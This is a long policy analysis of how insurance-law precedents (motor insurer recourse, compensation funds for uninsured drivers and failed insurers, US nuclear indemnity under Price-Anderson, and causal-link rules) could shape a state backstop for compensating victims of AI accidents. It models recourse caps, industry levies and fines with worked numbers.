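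Under a Spanish law of 1995, a motor insurer that has compensated a victim can recover the money from a driver, owner or policyholder who caused the damage maliciously. The victim does not have to prove that the driver was merely careless, and the insurer has an incentive to prove malice. This right of recourse suits a pay-first system better than an exclusion for deliberate harm does, because it reserves the harshest treatment for the person who intended the harm.

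Legislators writing a rule for AI would have to distinguish a deliberate breach from deliberate harm. A developer that skips an audit to save money usually knows it is breaking a condition but does not want an accident. Excluding every deliberate breach would therefore leave victims unprotected in many of the cases where they need the pay-first rule.

### How much the state should take back

A right of recourse is worth only what its holder can collect. In *Colley*, the Court of Appeal assumed that Shuker could not pay any significant award, which is why Colley had to find someone else to sue. An insurer trying to recover from Shuker would have had the same difficulty. The existence of the right in motor law is therefore weak evidence that insurers recover much money. Before a state budgets for recourse against AI developers, it should ask motor insurers how much they collect and how much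 they spend collecting it.

Legislators might limit recourse even when the wrongdoer has money. Driving with worn brakes may be a minor fault, yet the resulting injuries could cost millions. Full recourse would make the motorist repay the whole sum, as if they had never bought insurance. Full recourse against the developer in the running example would take all of its $8bn and probably end the business, hurting employees and customers who had no part in the breach. A known limit would also help lenders estimate their risk.

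If the law capped recourse at $2bn, the victims would still receive their full $15bn, but the state would bear twice as much of the cost.

| | Full recourse | Recourse capped at $2bn |
|---|---|---|
| State pays out | $14bn | $14bn |
| State recovers | $8bn | $2bn |
| State's final cost | $6bn | $12bn |
| Developer loses | $8bn | $2bn |
| Most the developer would pay for a yearly audit | $160m | $40m |

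The last row uses the earlier odds of an accident, 2% a year without the audit and 1% with it. The audit would cost $100m and be worth $150m to society. With a $2bn cap, the developer would skip it, because the expected penalty for the breach would be only $40m.

A higher cap could protect the developer without losing useful deterrence. Let *L* be the harm from an accident, *p* its probability if the developer breaks the condition, and *q* its lower probability if the developer complies. Compliance reduces the expected harm by (*p* − *q*)*L*. If recourse is limited to *R*, and a developer that complies loses nothing, compliance saves the developer *pR*. The two are equal when

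*R* = *L* × (*p* − *q*) / *p*.

The fraction is the share of the risk that compliance removes. The audit halves the risk of a $15bn accident, so the cap should be half that amount, or $7.5bn. A developer facing that cap would buy any audit that cost less than $150m, which is what society would want. A lesser duty that cut the risk by 2% would need a cap of only $300m. This is a reason to set low caps for paperwork conditions and high caps for important safeguards.

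The formula assumes that the state always proves the breach and collects what it is owed. If it succeeded only half the time, the cap would have to double to $15bn, which is more than the developer owns. A low cap makes sense only for minor conditions or when another penalty provides most of the deterrence. In motor law, for example, driving without insurance is a criminal offence even if nobody gets hurt.

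A fixed cap also helps rich firms most. A start-up with $1bn would lose everything with or without a $2bn cap. The developer with $8bn would save $6bn. A company with $50bn could repay the state's full $14bn, but the cap would save it $12bn and leave taxpayers to bear that loss. A cap set as a share of each developer's assets would avoid this, although it might encourage developers to move assets into related companies. A simpler rule would keep a cap for minor breaches and remove it when a developer knowingly ignored a major safeguard.

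### Cars that drive themselves

Britain has already adapted the pay-first rule to accidents caused by software. Under the *Automated and Electric Vehicles Act 2018*, if an insured automated vehicle causes an accident while driving itself, the insurer is liable for the damage. The limit on liability for property damage is the same as in ordinary motor insurance. Compensation falls if the injured person was partly to blame.

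The Act treats a missed software update much as a backstop might treat a missed audit. An update is "safety-critical" if the vehicle would be unsafe to use without it. If an owner ignores one, and as a direct result the car hits a pedestrian while driving itself, the insurer must pay the pedestrian. It can recover the money from the owner if the owner knew, or ought to have known, that the update was safety-critical. The same rule applies if the owner made software changes that the policy prohibited.

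The policy may exclude or limit compensation for the injuries of an insured person who failed to install the update. The pedestrian, who could not have prevented that breach, is therefore protected, while the owner who committed it bears the consequences. If an insured person did not buy the policy, such as a relative who borrows the car, prohibited software changes count against them only if they knew that the policy prohibited the changes.

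An insurer can recover a payout from the policyholder only "to the extent provided for by the policy". It can therefore agree to recover less, perhaps to attract customers. That may be harmless in a market with many careful drivers, but in an AI backstop the state would bear most of the cost. The law should fix the state's right to recover so that a developer and its primary insurer cannot agree to reduce or waive it.

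The Act also makes victims' claims easier to prove. In an ordinary motor case, the victim must first win a judgment against a driver, usually by proving carelessness. When the car drives itself, the victim only has to show that the car caused the accident. The insurer can then claim from anyone else who was legally responsible, such as a manufacturer that supplied faulty software. If the insurer recovers more than it paid the victim, the victim receives the difference.

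This would help with the problem of divided blame described earlier. If a developer were responsible for only a third of a $15bn accident, the victims would have to pursue its customers for the rest under ordinary liability law. Under a backstop modelled on the 2018 Act, they would receive the full $15bn at once. The state would then argue with the developer and its customers over their shares, and would bear the loss if the customers could not pay.

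The 2018 Act's rules on insurers' liability will stay in place under the Automated Vehicles Act 2024, according to HCR Law's *Introduction of driverless vehicles* (2026). Under its *Automated Vehicles Act implementation programme*, the government plans to bring the rest of the 2024 Act's system into effect in 2027.

The motor insurance model would be harder to apply to AI in general. A collision happens at a particular time and place, and investigators can usually establish whether the car was driving itself. But an AI system might write faulty code that an engineer approves and a company installs months later, or give advice that someone misunderstands. If the state promised to pay for every loss "caused" by an AI system, it would need a workable definition of cause. Otherwise, it could end up insuring ordinary business failures in which AI played only a small part.

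## Compensation funds for uninsured and insolvent cases, from 1946

A pay-first rule does not help a victim when the wrongdoer never bought insurance or the insurer has gone bankrupt. Many countries cover these two cases with compensation funds, which the insurance industry usually finances.

An AI backstop would have both gaps, because a developer might keep operating after the state had ended its cover, and a primary insurer might fail after a large accident. A fund could also cover the missing $6bn in the running example, if the law made the other developers pay for it.

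### Drivers without insurance

Some British drivers ignored the duty to insure. On 31 December 1945 the Minister of War Transport and the country's motor insurers agreed to set up the Motor Insurers' Bureau, which later paid Daniel Colley. The Bureau's agreement with the government, as published in MIB (2015), lets a victim claim from the Bureau if the driver has not paid a court judgment within seven days, whether or not the driver was insured and whatever the reason for not paying. In return, the victim transfers the judgment to the Bureau, which can then pursue the driver for the money, much as a motor insurer can under section 151.

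Under the agreement, the Bureau also does not reimburse other insurers or pay for losses that the victim's own insurance covers, even if the victim forgot to claim in time. It pays at most £1m for all the property damage from one event and counts claims towards that limit in the order they arrive, so late claimants may get nothing. A passenger who knew that the driver was uninsured normally has no claim.

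Ireland has a similar bureau. In *The Law Society of Ireland -v- The Motor Insurers' Bureau of Ireland* (2017), Mr Justice O'Donnell of the Supreme Court of Ireland explained why insurers can tolerate such a scheme. They can estimate the yearly cost of uninsured driving, add it to their premiums, and press for better enforcement to reduce it. The cost is always a fraction of their total claims, and because every insurer shares it, it hardly affects competition.

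None of this would be true of uninsured AI developers. There are few of them, so a fund might pay nothing for ten years and then face a $15bn accident.

The Irish bureau also pays when an insurer has rejected a policy because the driver broke its terms. O'Donnell thought this reasonable, since the insurer had been willing to take on that driver and could pursue him or her afterwards. An AI fund with the same remit would protect victims of a breach if the backstop law had no pay-first rule or an incomplete one. But the fund should be set up by statute, because either side can end the British agreement with a year's notice, and victims, who are not parties to it, have no say.

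### Insurers that fail

In the United States, a federal initiative of the late 1960s would have created a national guarantee for insurance, like the one for bank deposits. State regulators feared a federal takeover of their work, so their association, the NAIC, drafted a model law for state guaranty funds instead. By the early 1970s, about three quarters of the states had adopted something close to it, according to *The Moral Hazard of Insuring the Insurers* (Bohn and Hall, 1999).

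An insurer must join the fund to get a licence in the state. The fund acts only when a member becomes officially insolvent. It then takes over the company's files and pays its claims as the company would have done, up to a limit. State regulators sell the company's assets and give the fund the proceeds, which averaged 37 cents for each dollar of assets the company held before it failed.

The fund raises the rest after an insolvency through assessments on the surviving insurers, in proportion to their premiums in the state. Most states limit these to 2% of an insurer's premiums a year. Alabama's limit is 1%, according to the NAIC's chart of state laws. Most states let insurers factor assessments into their prices, and many give them a credit against state taxes, so customers and taxpayers bear part of the cost.

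The *2025 Summary of Property and Casualty Insurance Guaranty Fund Statutes* (2025), from the funds' national association (NCIGF), lists the funds' limits. Most states pay no more than $300,000 on a claim, although Tennessee pays only up to $100,000 and Michigan up to $5m. Injured workers usually receive their full compensation. Many funds refuse claims by policyholders whose net worth exceeds a threshold, typically between $10m and $50m. Many can also recover from a wealthy policyholder the money they pay to its victims. A few states, including Ohio and Missouri, exclude some of these victims' claims as well, which leaves the victims to pursue the policyholder.

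These limits suit car crashes and house fires, but would make a fund nearly useless after a $15bn AI accident. The association's model law caps the total for any one policyholder at $10m, according to a summary by NCIGF. If the developer's primary insurer failed, a fund with that cap would replace 1% of the developer's $1bn of cover, enough to pay 33 people $300,000 each. Because a fund takes the failed insurer's place, it could probably also use any defence that a missed audit had given the insurer.

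New York set up its fund in 1947 and, unlike the other states, collects the money in advance. In the 1990s it kept between $150m and $200m and charged insurers whenever the balance fell below $150m. Collecting in advance makes money available at once, but a fund also needs a way to keep raising it. No insurer failed in the year to March 2025, but Britain's Financial Services Compensation Scheme still paid £134m to customers of insurers that had failed earlier, according to Insurance Post's *FSCS pays out £134m despite zero insurance firm failures*.

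### Setanta and the space between two funds

Setanta, a Maltese company that sold motor insurance in Ireland, collapsed in 2014. Its liquidator estimated that it had left 1,750 claims worth between €88m and €95m (O'Donoghue, *The Irish taxpayer will pick up the tab for bust Setanta Insurance*).

Ireland had two funds that might have paid Setanta's victims. The state-backed Insurance Compensation Fund covered insolvent insurers but paid only 65% of a claim, up to €825,000. The Motor Insurers' Bureau of Ireland, which the industry finances, paid claims almost in full but usually handled those involving uninsured and untraced drivers. The Law Society of Ireland argued that the Bureau should pay. The Bureau had promised to pay motor judgments that drivers left unpaid, whatever the reason, and read literally, that included the failure of the driver's insurer.

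Two lower courts agreed with the Law Society, but the Supreme Court reversed them by five to two in May 2017. O'Donnell accepted that victims have no reason to care why a policy fails to pay, but he did not believe that insurers had meant to guarantee one another's debts. An insurer that charges too little attracts customers, so it may have a large share of the market by the time it fails. Three earlier Irish failures had left deficits of €139m, €164m and €1.158bn. If some of the surviving insurers could not pay their share of such a sum, the others would have to pay more and might fail in turn. The Bureau would probably have to close, and victims of uninsured drivers would lose their protection too.

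The Bureau's right to recover its payments from drivers also counted against the Law Society. Recovering from a driver who never bought insurance is fair, but Setanta's customers had bought it, as the law required, and could have lost their homes because the company failed.

The ruling left victims with 65% of what they were owed. Some had sued the drivers for the other 35%, according to the parliamentary debate in the Oireachtas' *Insurance (Amendment) Bill 2018* (2018). Four years after the collapse, victims had received nothing on about 750 claims.

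Parliament then raised compensation to 100% for third-party victims, including Setanta's. Irish Statute Book's *Insurance (Amendment) Act 2018* (2018) also set up a second insolvency fund, managed by the Bureau, to meet the industry's share of future failures. The government planned to charge 2% of motor premiums until the fund reached €150m, then 1% until it reached €200m, which it expected to take about seven years. Insurers had asked for this arrangement after objecting to an earlier proposal that they pay 35% of the claims after each failure. They argued that an open-ended liability would raise their capital costs and put off new entrants.

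Payment remained slow. The Irish Examiner's *Court approves payment of €2.1m to meet cost of claims* reports that the tenth batch of Setanta payments since 2016 came after 2020 and covered 50 claims.

European law had not required Ireland to do any better. Its rules on funds for uninsured drivers did not extend to insolvent insurers until the European Union's *Directive (EU) 2021/2118* (2021). Each member state must now have a body that pays residents when the insurer of the driver who injured them is insolvent:

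1. The victim claims from the body in their own country, which has three months to make an offer or explain why it will not.
2. If the victim accepts an offer, the body must pay within three months.
3. It then claims the money back from the equivalent body in the insurer's home country, which normally has six months to pay.

Neither body can recover the money from a driver whose policy would have covered the accident. If these rules had applied to Setanta, its victims would have claimed in Ireland and Malta would have borne the cost, which seems right, since Malta had authorised the company. Ireland adopted the new rules in 2024, as William Fry's *Motor Insurance Insolvency Compensation Act 2024 Takes Effect* explains. Outside motor insurance, protection still varies widely between countries. The EU's insurance authority, EIOPA (2026), has recommended common standards, including a maximum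 time for payment.

An AI backstop could easily produce a dispute like Setanta's. If a developer missed an audit, the state might argue that the developer's cover was no longer valid and that a fund for uninsured developers should pay. The fund might answer that the developer was insured and the state was refusing to honour the cover. For the equivalent dispute between a motor insurer and the fund for uninsured drivers, the directive requires each country to decide in advance which of them pays first, and they can argue about the final bill later. A backstop law should likewise specify whether the state or the fund pays first.

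People harmed by AI may also live in a different country from the developer. Letting them claim in their own country would help them, but it would require a treaty, and a government might not agree to reimburse $15bn of harm abroad just because it had licensed the developer.

### Evidence on risk-taking

Guaranty funds can make insurers less careful, because customers who know that the fund will pay have little reason to avoid a weak company. Bohn and Hall compare selling a policy to taking out a loan, since the insurer receives premiums now and pays claims later. In a competitive market,

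*P* − *C* = E(*L*) / (1 + *r*),

where *P* is the premium, *C* the insurer's running costs, E(*L*) the losses it expects to pay next year and *r* the interest rate. At 5% interest, an insurer that expects $105 of claims collects $100 after costs. If customers thought there was an even chance that it would pay nothing, they would offer only about half as much. With a fund behind the insurer they will pay the full $100, so a company on the edge of bankruptcy can raise cash almost as cheaply as a sound one. Its owners have little left to lose and may gamble with the money.

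Bohn and Hall looked for this pattern among American property and casualty insurers that failed between 1987 and 1995. Premiums had grown unusually fast before the failures, especially in types of insurance where claims take years to arrive and the "loan" lasts longest. They had earlier found that resolving a failure cost between 100% and 120% of the insurer's assets, compared with about a third for banks. But a sample of failed companies cannot prove that the funds were responsible, because fast growth at low prices can ruin an insurer without any guarantee. Bohn and Hall did not present their results as a formal test of causation.

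States passed their fund laws at different times between 1969 and 1982. Mayers, Lee and Smith used this variation in *Guaranty Funds and Risktaking* and found that insurers' investments became riskier after the laws passed. The increase was significant only for stock insurers, which belong to shareholders. That fits the theory, because shareholders keep the profits of a successful gamble and the fund absorbs much of the loss if it fails.

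Insurers can also take risks by setting aside too little for future claims. Lee and Smith, in *Property-Casualty Insurance Guaranty Funds and Insurer Vulnerability to Misfortune*, found that insurers' reserves fell after states created guaranty funds. The evidence was strongest for policies that cover businesses against several risks at once, and weaker for home insurance. Other changes in the industry could have affected the results, but a single national event is less likely to explain them because states created their funds at different times.

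More recent evidence points to a narrower effect. *Market discipline and government guarantees* (Deng, Leverty and colleagues, 2025) used differences in what state funds guarantee, and found that the guarantees made little difference overall to how strongly an insurer's financing responded to its risk. The exception was around A−, a key grade from the rating agency A.M. Best. When an insurer fell from that grade, growth in its unguaranteed business dropped relative to growth in its guaranteed business, apparently because customers without a guarantee noticed the downgrade and went elsewhere.

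These studies are about insurers, so they apply most directly to a fund that covers the failure of a primary insurer. With such a fund, developers might buy the cheapest policy that met the backstop's requirements, without checking whether the insurer could survive an accident. A fund for the missing $6bn would have a different effect, because it would pay the victims while the developer still lost its $8bn through recourse. But a developer could leave more of the bill to that fund by keeping fewer assets in the business.

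Guaranty funds normally charge every insurer the same percentage of its premiums, so a reckless company pays no more than a careful one of the same size. In *Risk-Based Premiums for Insurance Guaranty Funds* (1988), Cummins derived charges that rise with risk, including a formula for insurers whose liabilities can jump after a catastrophe, which is the case closest to AI. But the formulas assume that the fund is certain to pay, which would be doubtful if it depended on a handful of developers.

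A simpler risk-based charge could use net assets. The $8bn developer leaves $6bn unpaid after its accident. A start-up with $1bn would leave $13bn unpaid, and a company with $14bn or more would leave nothing unpaid. If the fund assumed that all three skipped their audits and so each had a 2% chance of an accident, it would charge the $8bn developer $120m a year, the start-up $260m and the richest company nothing. This would reward developers for keeping money in the business. But the start-up would pay more than a quarter of its assets every year, so the charge would shut out some useful firms, as would the minimum asset requirements that Shavell considered.

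### Charging the other developers

Suppose the law makes five other developers share the $6bn equally after the accident, so that each owes $1.2bn. If one of them is the start-up with $1bn, it cannot pay its full share. If it paid nothing, the other four would each owe $1.5bn, and if another failed, the last three would each owe $2bn. The Irish Supreme Court worried about this domino effect, though with a much smaller sum at stake. Powell (2024) likewise lists a "death spiral" among the possible consequences of heavy losses for American guaranty funds.

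Other developers would probably have to pay at a bad time. The accident might reveal a flaw that their models shared, or frighten customers and investors away from the whole industry. A car insurer's failure does not usually lead to more claims against other insurers, but an AI accident could leave several developers facing claims of their own just as they had to pay for someone else's.

An annual limit on the levy would protect the surviving firms, but the levy would need a suitable base. If the five developers paid $1bn a year in insurance premiums between them, a 2% levy on those premiums would raise $20m a year, and collecting $6bn would take 300 years. A 2% levy on revenue would be more realistic, because combined revenue of $100bn would yield $2bn a year and cover the shortfall in three years. Victims should not have to wait three years for money they need for medical care or to keep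 a business open.

The fund could instead collect the money before an accident or borrow it afterwards. The table assumes that the fund either collects the money over seven years, as in Ireland, or takes out a ten-year loan at 5% interest.

| | Levy after the accident | Fund built in advance | Loan after the accident |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who contributes | The five other developers | All six developers | The five other developers |
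| Each one pays | $1.2bn at once | $143m a year for seven years | $155m a year for ten years |
| Total for each | $1.2bn | $1bn | $1.55bn |

Of these methods, only building the fund in advance makes the careless developer contribute, because the developer has no money left after the accident. But the Irish timetable assumed that no insurer would fail before the fund was full. If the AI accident happened after two years, the fund would hold about $1.7bn and be $4.3bn short.

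Borrowing could fill that gap. Powell suggests arranging the credit beforehand, and NCIGF's model law provides for borrowing after a catastrophe. Lenders to an AI fund would depend on five companies in a shaken industry for repayment, so they might insist on a state guarantee. Before anything went wrong, the developers would also need to accept a duty to pay, as American reactor operators do with their retrospective premiums.

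If companies had to repay a loan for ten years, new developers could undercut them because they wouldn't be paying for the old accident. Powell's proposals for insurance include a tax on new firms to match the assessments. For AI, the law could charge every developer in the market each year, whether or not it existed at the time of the accident.

Careful developers would still have a fair complaint about paying for the accident of a rival that skipped its audits. The rival would have saved money and might have released its models sooner, so it would already have taken customers from them. O'Donnell pointed out that a failed insurer's conduct may likewise have already reduced the profits of its solvent competitors.

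On the other hand, companies that expect to share the cost have a reason to watch one another. With only five contributors, each would bear a fifth of the shortfall, so it would be worth reporting a rival's missed audit. Companies could do that only if they knew about it, which is an argument for making the state publish whether each developer has passed its audit.

The state may most practically pay the victims immediately and recover the $6bn from the industry over about ten years, with a yearly limit on what each developer owes. Taxpayers would lose money if several developers failed together, but a levy on the industry could not have paid the victims in that case.

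## Nuclear indemnity and penalties for unsafe operators, from 1957

American law already spreads the cost of nuclear accidents across the industry in a similar way. Congress opened nuclear energy to private companies in 1954, but uncertainty about who would pay for an accident held them back. The Price-Anderson Act of 1957 guaranteed money for victims and limited how much the companies could owe. In 2024 Congress extended the Act by 40 years, to the end of 2065.

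Price-Anderson makes cover a condition of the licence to run a reactor, rather than making safety a condition of cover as the backstop in the running example does. A reactor keeps its cover for as long as it operates, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Price-Anderson Act* (2025). If an operator breaks safety rules, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which licenses reactors, can fine it or shut it down, but the breach does not reduce the compensation victims can receive.

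### Three layers of money

The Congressional Research Service set out the sums as they stood in February 2025:

1. The operator's private insurance pays the first $500m.
2. The owners of all 95 large commercial reactors then pay "retrospective premiums", which fall due only after an accident. Each reactor owes up to $158m, for a total of $15bn. A surcharge of up to 5% can bring the two layers together to about $16.3bn.
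3. Above that, Congress decides whether to pay victims and where to find the money.

In a $15bn accident, private insurance would pay $500m and reactor owners would owe premiums of about $153m per reactor. Owners don't have to pay more than $24.7m a year per reactor, so collecting the full sum would take just over six years. To pay victims sooner, the NRC can ask Congress for the money or borrow it from the Treasury, and repay it with interest from the premiums, under the U.S. Code's *Indemnification and limitation of liability*. Both options need Congress's approval, which a law for AI could give in advance.

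A careless operator owes the same $153m as the careful ones, and the Act does not provide for the others to recover their payments from it. But a severe accident would destroy the operator's own reactor, which gives it a strong reason to take care. An AI developer might lose less, because an accident need not damage its model. The shares would also be much larger in AI. If six developers split the same bill equally, each would owe about $2.4bn.

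Claims from an American nuclear accident have never exceeded the first layer of insurance. The largest claims, about $71m in total, followed the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in 1979. Nobody has had to collect retrospective premiums, so the scheme's long history is weak evidence that owners would pay them on time.

The third layer is even less certain. The 2011 Fukushima disaster in Japan involved three reactors and caused more than $90bn of damage to the public. For a similar American accident, the Congressional Research Service put the industry's liability limit at $47.8bn, so victims would depend on Congress for more than $42bn. The Act commits Congress to "full and prompt compensation". The President must propose a plan within 90 days of a court finding that claims may exceed the limit, but Congress can reject it.

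The Act does provide a better way to divide limited money than "first come, first served". Once a court finds that claims may exceed the limit, insurers and the government need its approval to pay out more than 15% of that limit. The court can then rank kinds of claim and reserve money for illnesses that appear years later. In the earlier example of a $25bn AI accident and a $20bn limit, victims could receive $3bn quickly while the court decided how to share the other $17bn.

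Operators of reactors below 100 megawatts pay no retrospective premiums and need at most $74m of private insurance. The government covers further claims up to a total of $560m, which is also the limit of the operator's liability. A small reactor can presumably do less damage than a large one. The same may not be true of AI developers, since a small one could release a model capable of as much harm as a large company's.

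### Operators that do not pay

If an owner cannot or will not pay its retrospective premium, the NRC may guarantee the payment so that victims do not have to wait for it. In return, the NRC can require a lien (a claim secured on particular property) over the reactor, its revenue or the owner's other assets. The owner may also have to agree in advance to lose its licence automatically.

A lien would be valuable to an AI backstop. In the running example, when the developer also owed $6bn to lenders, the state recovered only $5.6bn of the developer's $8bn in assets. If the state had a lien on all those assets that ranked ahead of the lenders' claims, it would recover the full $8bn. The lenders would receive nothing, so they would probably charge more for loans or demand proof that the developer was meeting its safety conditions.

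Automatic loss of the licence is a strong threat to a profitable operator. But carrying out the threat could be self-defeating, because an operator that cannot run its reactor has no income to repay the government.

### Claims without proof of fault

Victims of a large nuclear accident may have to prove only that the accident harmed them, not that anyone was careless. In 1966 Congress provided for operators and contractors to give up certain legal defences after an "extraordinary nuclear occurrence", meaning one that causes substantial damage beyond the site. They cannot argue that they were not at fault or that the victim was partly to blame. They also cannot argue that a claim is too late if the victim sues within three years of discovering the injury and its cause.

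Waiving these defences against the victim's claim does not override the terms of the insurance. If a policy excluded accidents after a missed inspection, the waiver alone would not make the insurer pay. The NRC addresses this separately through its power to set insurance terms, and its rules in the Code of Federal Regulations include a policy form that contains the waiver. A state that wanted to protect victims of AI accidents would likewise need to control both the grounds for liability and the wording of the primary insurance.

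The waiver also depends on an official decision about the size of the accident. In 1980, the NRC ruled that Three Mile Island was not an extraordinary nuclear occurrence (Brown 2021, *Legislative History of Government Contractor Indemnification Under the Price-Anderson Act*). Victims of an AI accident would face the same uncertainty if they had to wait for a regulator to call it a catastrophe. A published threshold, such as $1bn of reported losses, would make the outcome easier to predict.

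### Contractors with unconditional cover

The Department of Energy hires companies and universities to run most of its nuclear weapons plants and laboratories. The department must cover their liability for nuclear accidents, up to $16.6bn per accident in the United States. The contractors pay no premium for this cover, which also protects anyone else who may be liable, even an airline whose badly maintained plane crashes into a reactor.

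The Department of Energy's *Price-Anderson Act Report to Congress* (2023) explains that the cover applies even if a contractor caused the accident through gross negligence or wilful misconduct. The cover also applies if officials forget to put the required clause in the contract. Courts cannot award punitive damages, which punish a wrongdoer beyond the harm done, when the government would have to pay them. Victims are therefore well protected, but a reckless contractor pays nothing towards their compensation.

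The department argues that this arrangement is cheap. In 1998 the nuclear insurers estimated that they might offer each contractor $200m of cover, only about 2% of the government's promise, for between $500,000 and $2m a year. Premiums for 60 main contractors would have cost the department between $30m and $120m a year. The department says it has paid less in claims since then than this insurance would have cost. But there was no major accident in that period, and a single $15bn accident would cost as much as 125 years of premiums at the highest estimate.

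### Excluding wilful misconduct

Another American law, *Public Law 85-804* of 1958, lets the government cover contractors doing dangerous defence work. Unlike Price-Anderson, it lets officials decide whether to provide cover, so victims of some projects may have none from the government. According to the Department of Energy, it also excludes liability resulting from a contractor's gross negligence or wilful misconduct.

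A complete exclusion of that kind would hurt victims most in cases of the worst misconduct. Suppose a contractor with $8bn of assets and no private insurance deliberately disabled a safety system and caused a $15bn accident. Victims would receive at most $8bn, leaving at least $7bn of their losses uncompensated. If the contractor had merely been careless, the government would have paid them in full. The exclusion would therefore give victims a reason to play down the misconduct and the government a reason to prove it.

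The contract clause that the department quotes is narrower than the department's description of it. If a contractor's senior officials commit wilful misconduct or act in bad faith, the contractor loses cover for damage to its own property and for most claims by the government, but keeps cover for claims by other people. An AI backstop could use the same distinction. If a developer's executives deliberately switched off a safeguard, the state would refuse to pay for the developer's ruined data centre but would still compensate the public.

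### The fight over recourse

Congress spent much of the 1980s debating whether reckless contractors should repay the government. In June 1985 Keiki Kehoe, speaking for several environmental groups, proposed that the Department of Energy compensate the public in full after an accident and then sue any contractor whose negligence had caused it. Morris Udall, who chaired one of the House committees responsible for the Act, supported a version that limited these suits to fault more serious than negligence.

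According to Brown, who wrote a history for a group of the contractors, the contractors argued that courts could not reliably distinguish degrees of negligence, and that recourse would increase litigation and undermine the promise to cover everyone who might be liable. The department at first said it would not object to recourse for gross negligence or wilful misconduct, but four months later it opposed the idea because such imprecise terms might drive contractors away.

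The objection about imprecise terms would be weaker for a missed AI audit, since a developer has either passed the audit or not. The worry about litigation is harder to dismiss. A contractor with full cover has little reason to fight the victims' claims. If it expected to repay the government, it might delay payment by contesting every document and every estimate of the damage. The law could avoid that delay by requiring that victims be paid before fault is argued, as Britain does for self-driving cars.

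Some of the votes were close. A House committee split 21–21 in July 1987 on an amendment for penalties and recourse, and the full House rejected it 226–193 later that month. In March 1988 the Senate voted 53–41 to set aside a recourse proposal, even though an amendment had limited recovery to the contractor's award fee or the liability limit, whichever was less. The same day, it voted 94–0 for civil and criminal penalties, which became law that August.

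The House revived the idea of recourse in 2001, when it passed a bill that would have let the government recover money from a contractor whose managers committed intentional misconduct. Recovery was limited to the contractor's profit from the contract. Later House bills repeated the proposal, but Congress left it out of the final law in 2005.

### The size of the penalties

The 1988 law allowed fines of up to $100,000 for each violation of a nuclear safety rule, and each day of a continuing violation counted separately. By December 2024, adjustments for inflation had raised the maximum to $262,000 (Department of Energy, 2025). Officials must consider how serious the violation was and whether the contractor can pay and stay in business. A non-profit contractor's fines cannot exceed its fees for the year. Managers and employees who knowingly and wilfully break the rules can face criminal charges.

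In practice, the fines have been small. In 1997 the Department of Energy issued 13 violation notices, six of which carried penalties totalling $440,000. In 1998 it issued another 13, 11 of which carried penalties or other payments totalling $1,235,000, but it waived $425,625 of this because the law then exempted certain non-profit institutions. The department's *2000 Annual Report* lists penalties of $1,691,250 for that year, including $137,500 that it waived. Its *2005 Annual Report* lists $1,284,250 for 2005, after reductions of $453,750.

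After those waivers and reductions, penalties over the four years totalled about $4.1m. The government's losses were far larger. It settled claims from landowners near the Rocky Flats weapons plant in Colorado for $375m according to the Department of Energy, or about $325m according to Brown. It had earlier paid about $78m over a plant at Fernald, Ohio. In 2019 a subcontractor accidentally broke open a sealed radioactive source at the University of Washington. More than 200 people had to move out of their workplaces, and the incident cost about $150m.

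These figures show that fines have recovered almost none of what the government paid. At the current maximum, a single violation would have to continue for about 573 days before the contractor's fines reached $150m. The figures cannot show that the fines failed to deter carelessness, because some of the costliest claims concerned old pollution and the penalties do not apply to violations before August 1988.

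### Whether fines can replace recourse

A regulator can impose fines before anyone gets hurt, which is an important advantage over recourse. A developer that skips its audit faces recourse only if an accident follows, which in the running example has a 2% chance each year. A fine could follow every missed audit, so if the regulator always finds the breach, a fine of $150m a year deters as well as recourse of $7.5bn.

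The fine also works better against a small firm. The table shows the most each developer would pay for a yearly audit to avoid the penalty. The audit costs $100m.

| Penalty for skipping the audit | Developer with $8bn | Start-up with $1bn |
|---|---|---|
| Recourse of up to $7.5bn after an accident | $150m | $20m |
| A single fine of $262,000 | $0.26m | $0.26m |
| A fine of $262,000 a day, all year | $96m | $96m |
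| A fine of $150m a year | $150m | $150m |

Both developers would still be slightly better off skipping the audit even if they were fined the nuclear maximum every day. A single fine of that size would hardly matter to either. If the regulator found only half of all breaches, the $150m fine would have to double, as would a cap on recourse.

Fines cover much less of the state's costs. If the state could collect only a $150m fine after the $15bn accident, its final cost would rise from $6bn to $13.85bn. Five members of a House committee objected more broadly in 1987 that it was bad policy to protect a company from the cost of its own gross negligence.

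The Department of Energy replies that cover and safety enforcement support each other, because every contractor with cover must also obey the department's nuclear safety rules. It adds that without cover, good contractors might refuse the work and leave it to less competent ones. In 1987 several contractors said they might also stop working for the department if Congress adopted a plan with fines of up to $10m. Private contractors still run most of the sites, but Congress chose much lower fines, so nobody knows whether the larger ones would have driven them away.

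A regulator may also be reluctant to punish a company that the government needs. The department depends on its contractors to maintain nuclear weapons and clean up old sites, and it also decides whether to fine them. It has tried to limit this conflict by separating its enforcement office from the offices that manage budgets and schedules. A government that used a developer's models for defence or public services would need to separate these roles at least as much.

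Licensing powers can stop a dangerous operator even if it has no money, and the government can decline to renew a careless contractor's contract. A state that only reinsured AI developers would have neither power unless the law granted it. Congress chose between fines and recourse in 1988 as a political compromise, but an AI law could allow both. The state could then fine a developer for missing an audit and still recover money from it if an accident followed.

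## Requiring a link between the breach and the loss, from 1977

A state could protect some victims by limiting its right to refuse payment to cases where the breach was connected to the accident. Insurance law has several such causal-link rules, which legislators and judges adopted in place of a much harsher rule.

### Any breach ends the cover

The harsher rule concerned warranties. A warranty in an insurance policy is the policyholder's unconditional promise that something is true or that they will do something. Any breach, however trivial, automatically ended the cover. According to Merkin's *Insurance Law Reform in New Zealand*, English law developed the rule for ships in the wartime conditions of the late 18th and early 19th centuries. Parliament codified it in the Marine Insurance Act 1906, but it applied to every kind of insurance.

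Suppose a developer warrants that it will pass a yearly security audit, but then skips the audit. Its model later gives engineers the wrong figures for a bridge, and the bridge collapses. No security auditor would have checked those figures, yet the insurer would owe nothing.

British insurers did not try to justify the principles of the 1906 Act when the Law Commission reviewed consumer insurance, according to St John's Chambers' *Insurance Act 2015* (2018). Their trade association argued instead that the market could solve any problems without legislation.

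### New Zealand's test

New Zealand was the first common-law country to move away from the strict approach. Section 11 of its *Insurance Law Reform Act 1977* applies when a policy excludes or limits cover in certain circumstances because the insurer thought they would make a loss more likely. The insurer must still pay if the policyholder proves that those circumstances probably neither caused the loss nor contributed to it. Insurers cannot use the policy's terms to override this section.

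The Contracts of Insurance Act 2024 keeps this test, and will be fully in force by 15 November 2027 at the latest, according to Anthony Harper's *The Contracts of Insurance Act 2024* (2026). New Zealand Legislation's *Contracts of Insurance Bill* lists three kinds of term that escape the test:

- terms on the age, identity, qualifications or experience of a driver, pilot or other operator
- terms on where the loss must happen
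- terms that exclude commercial uses the policy does not permit.

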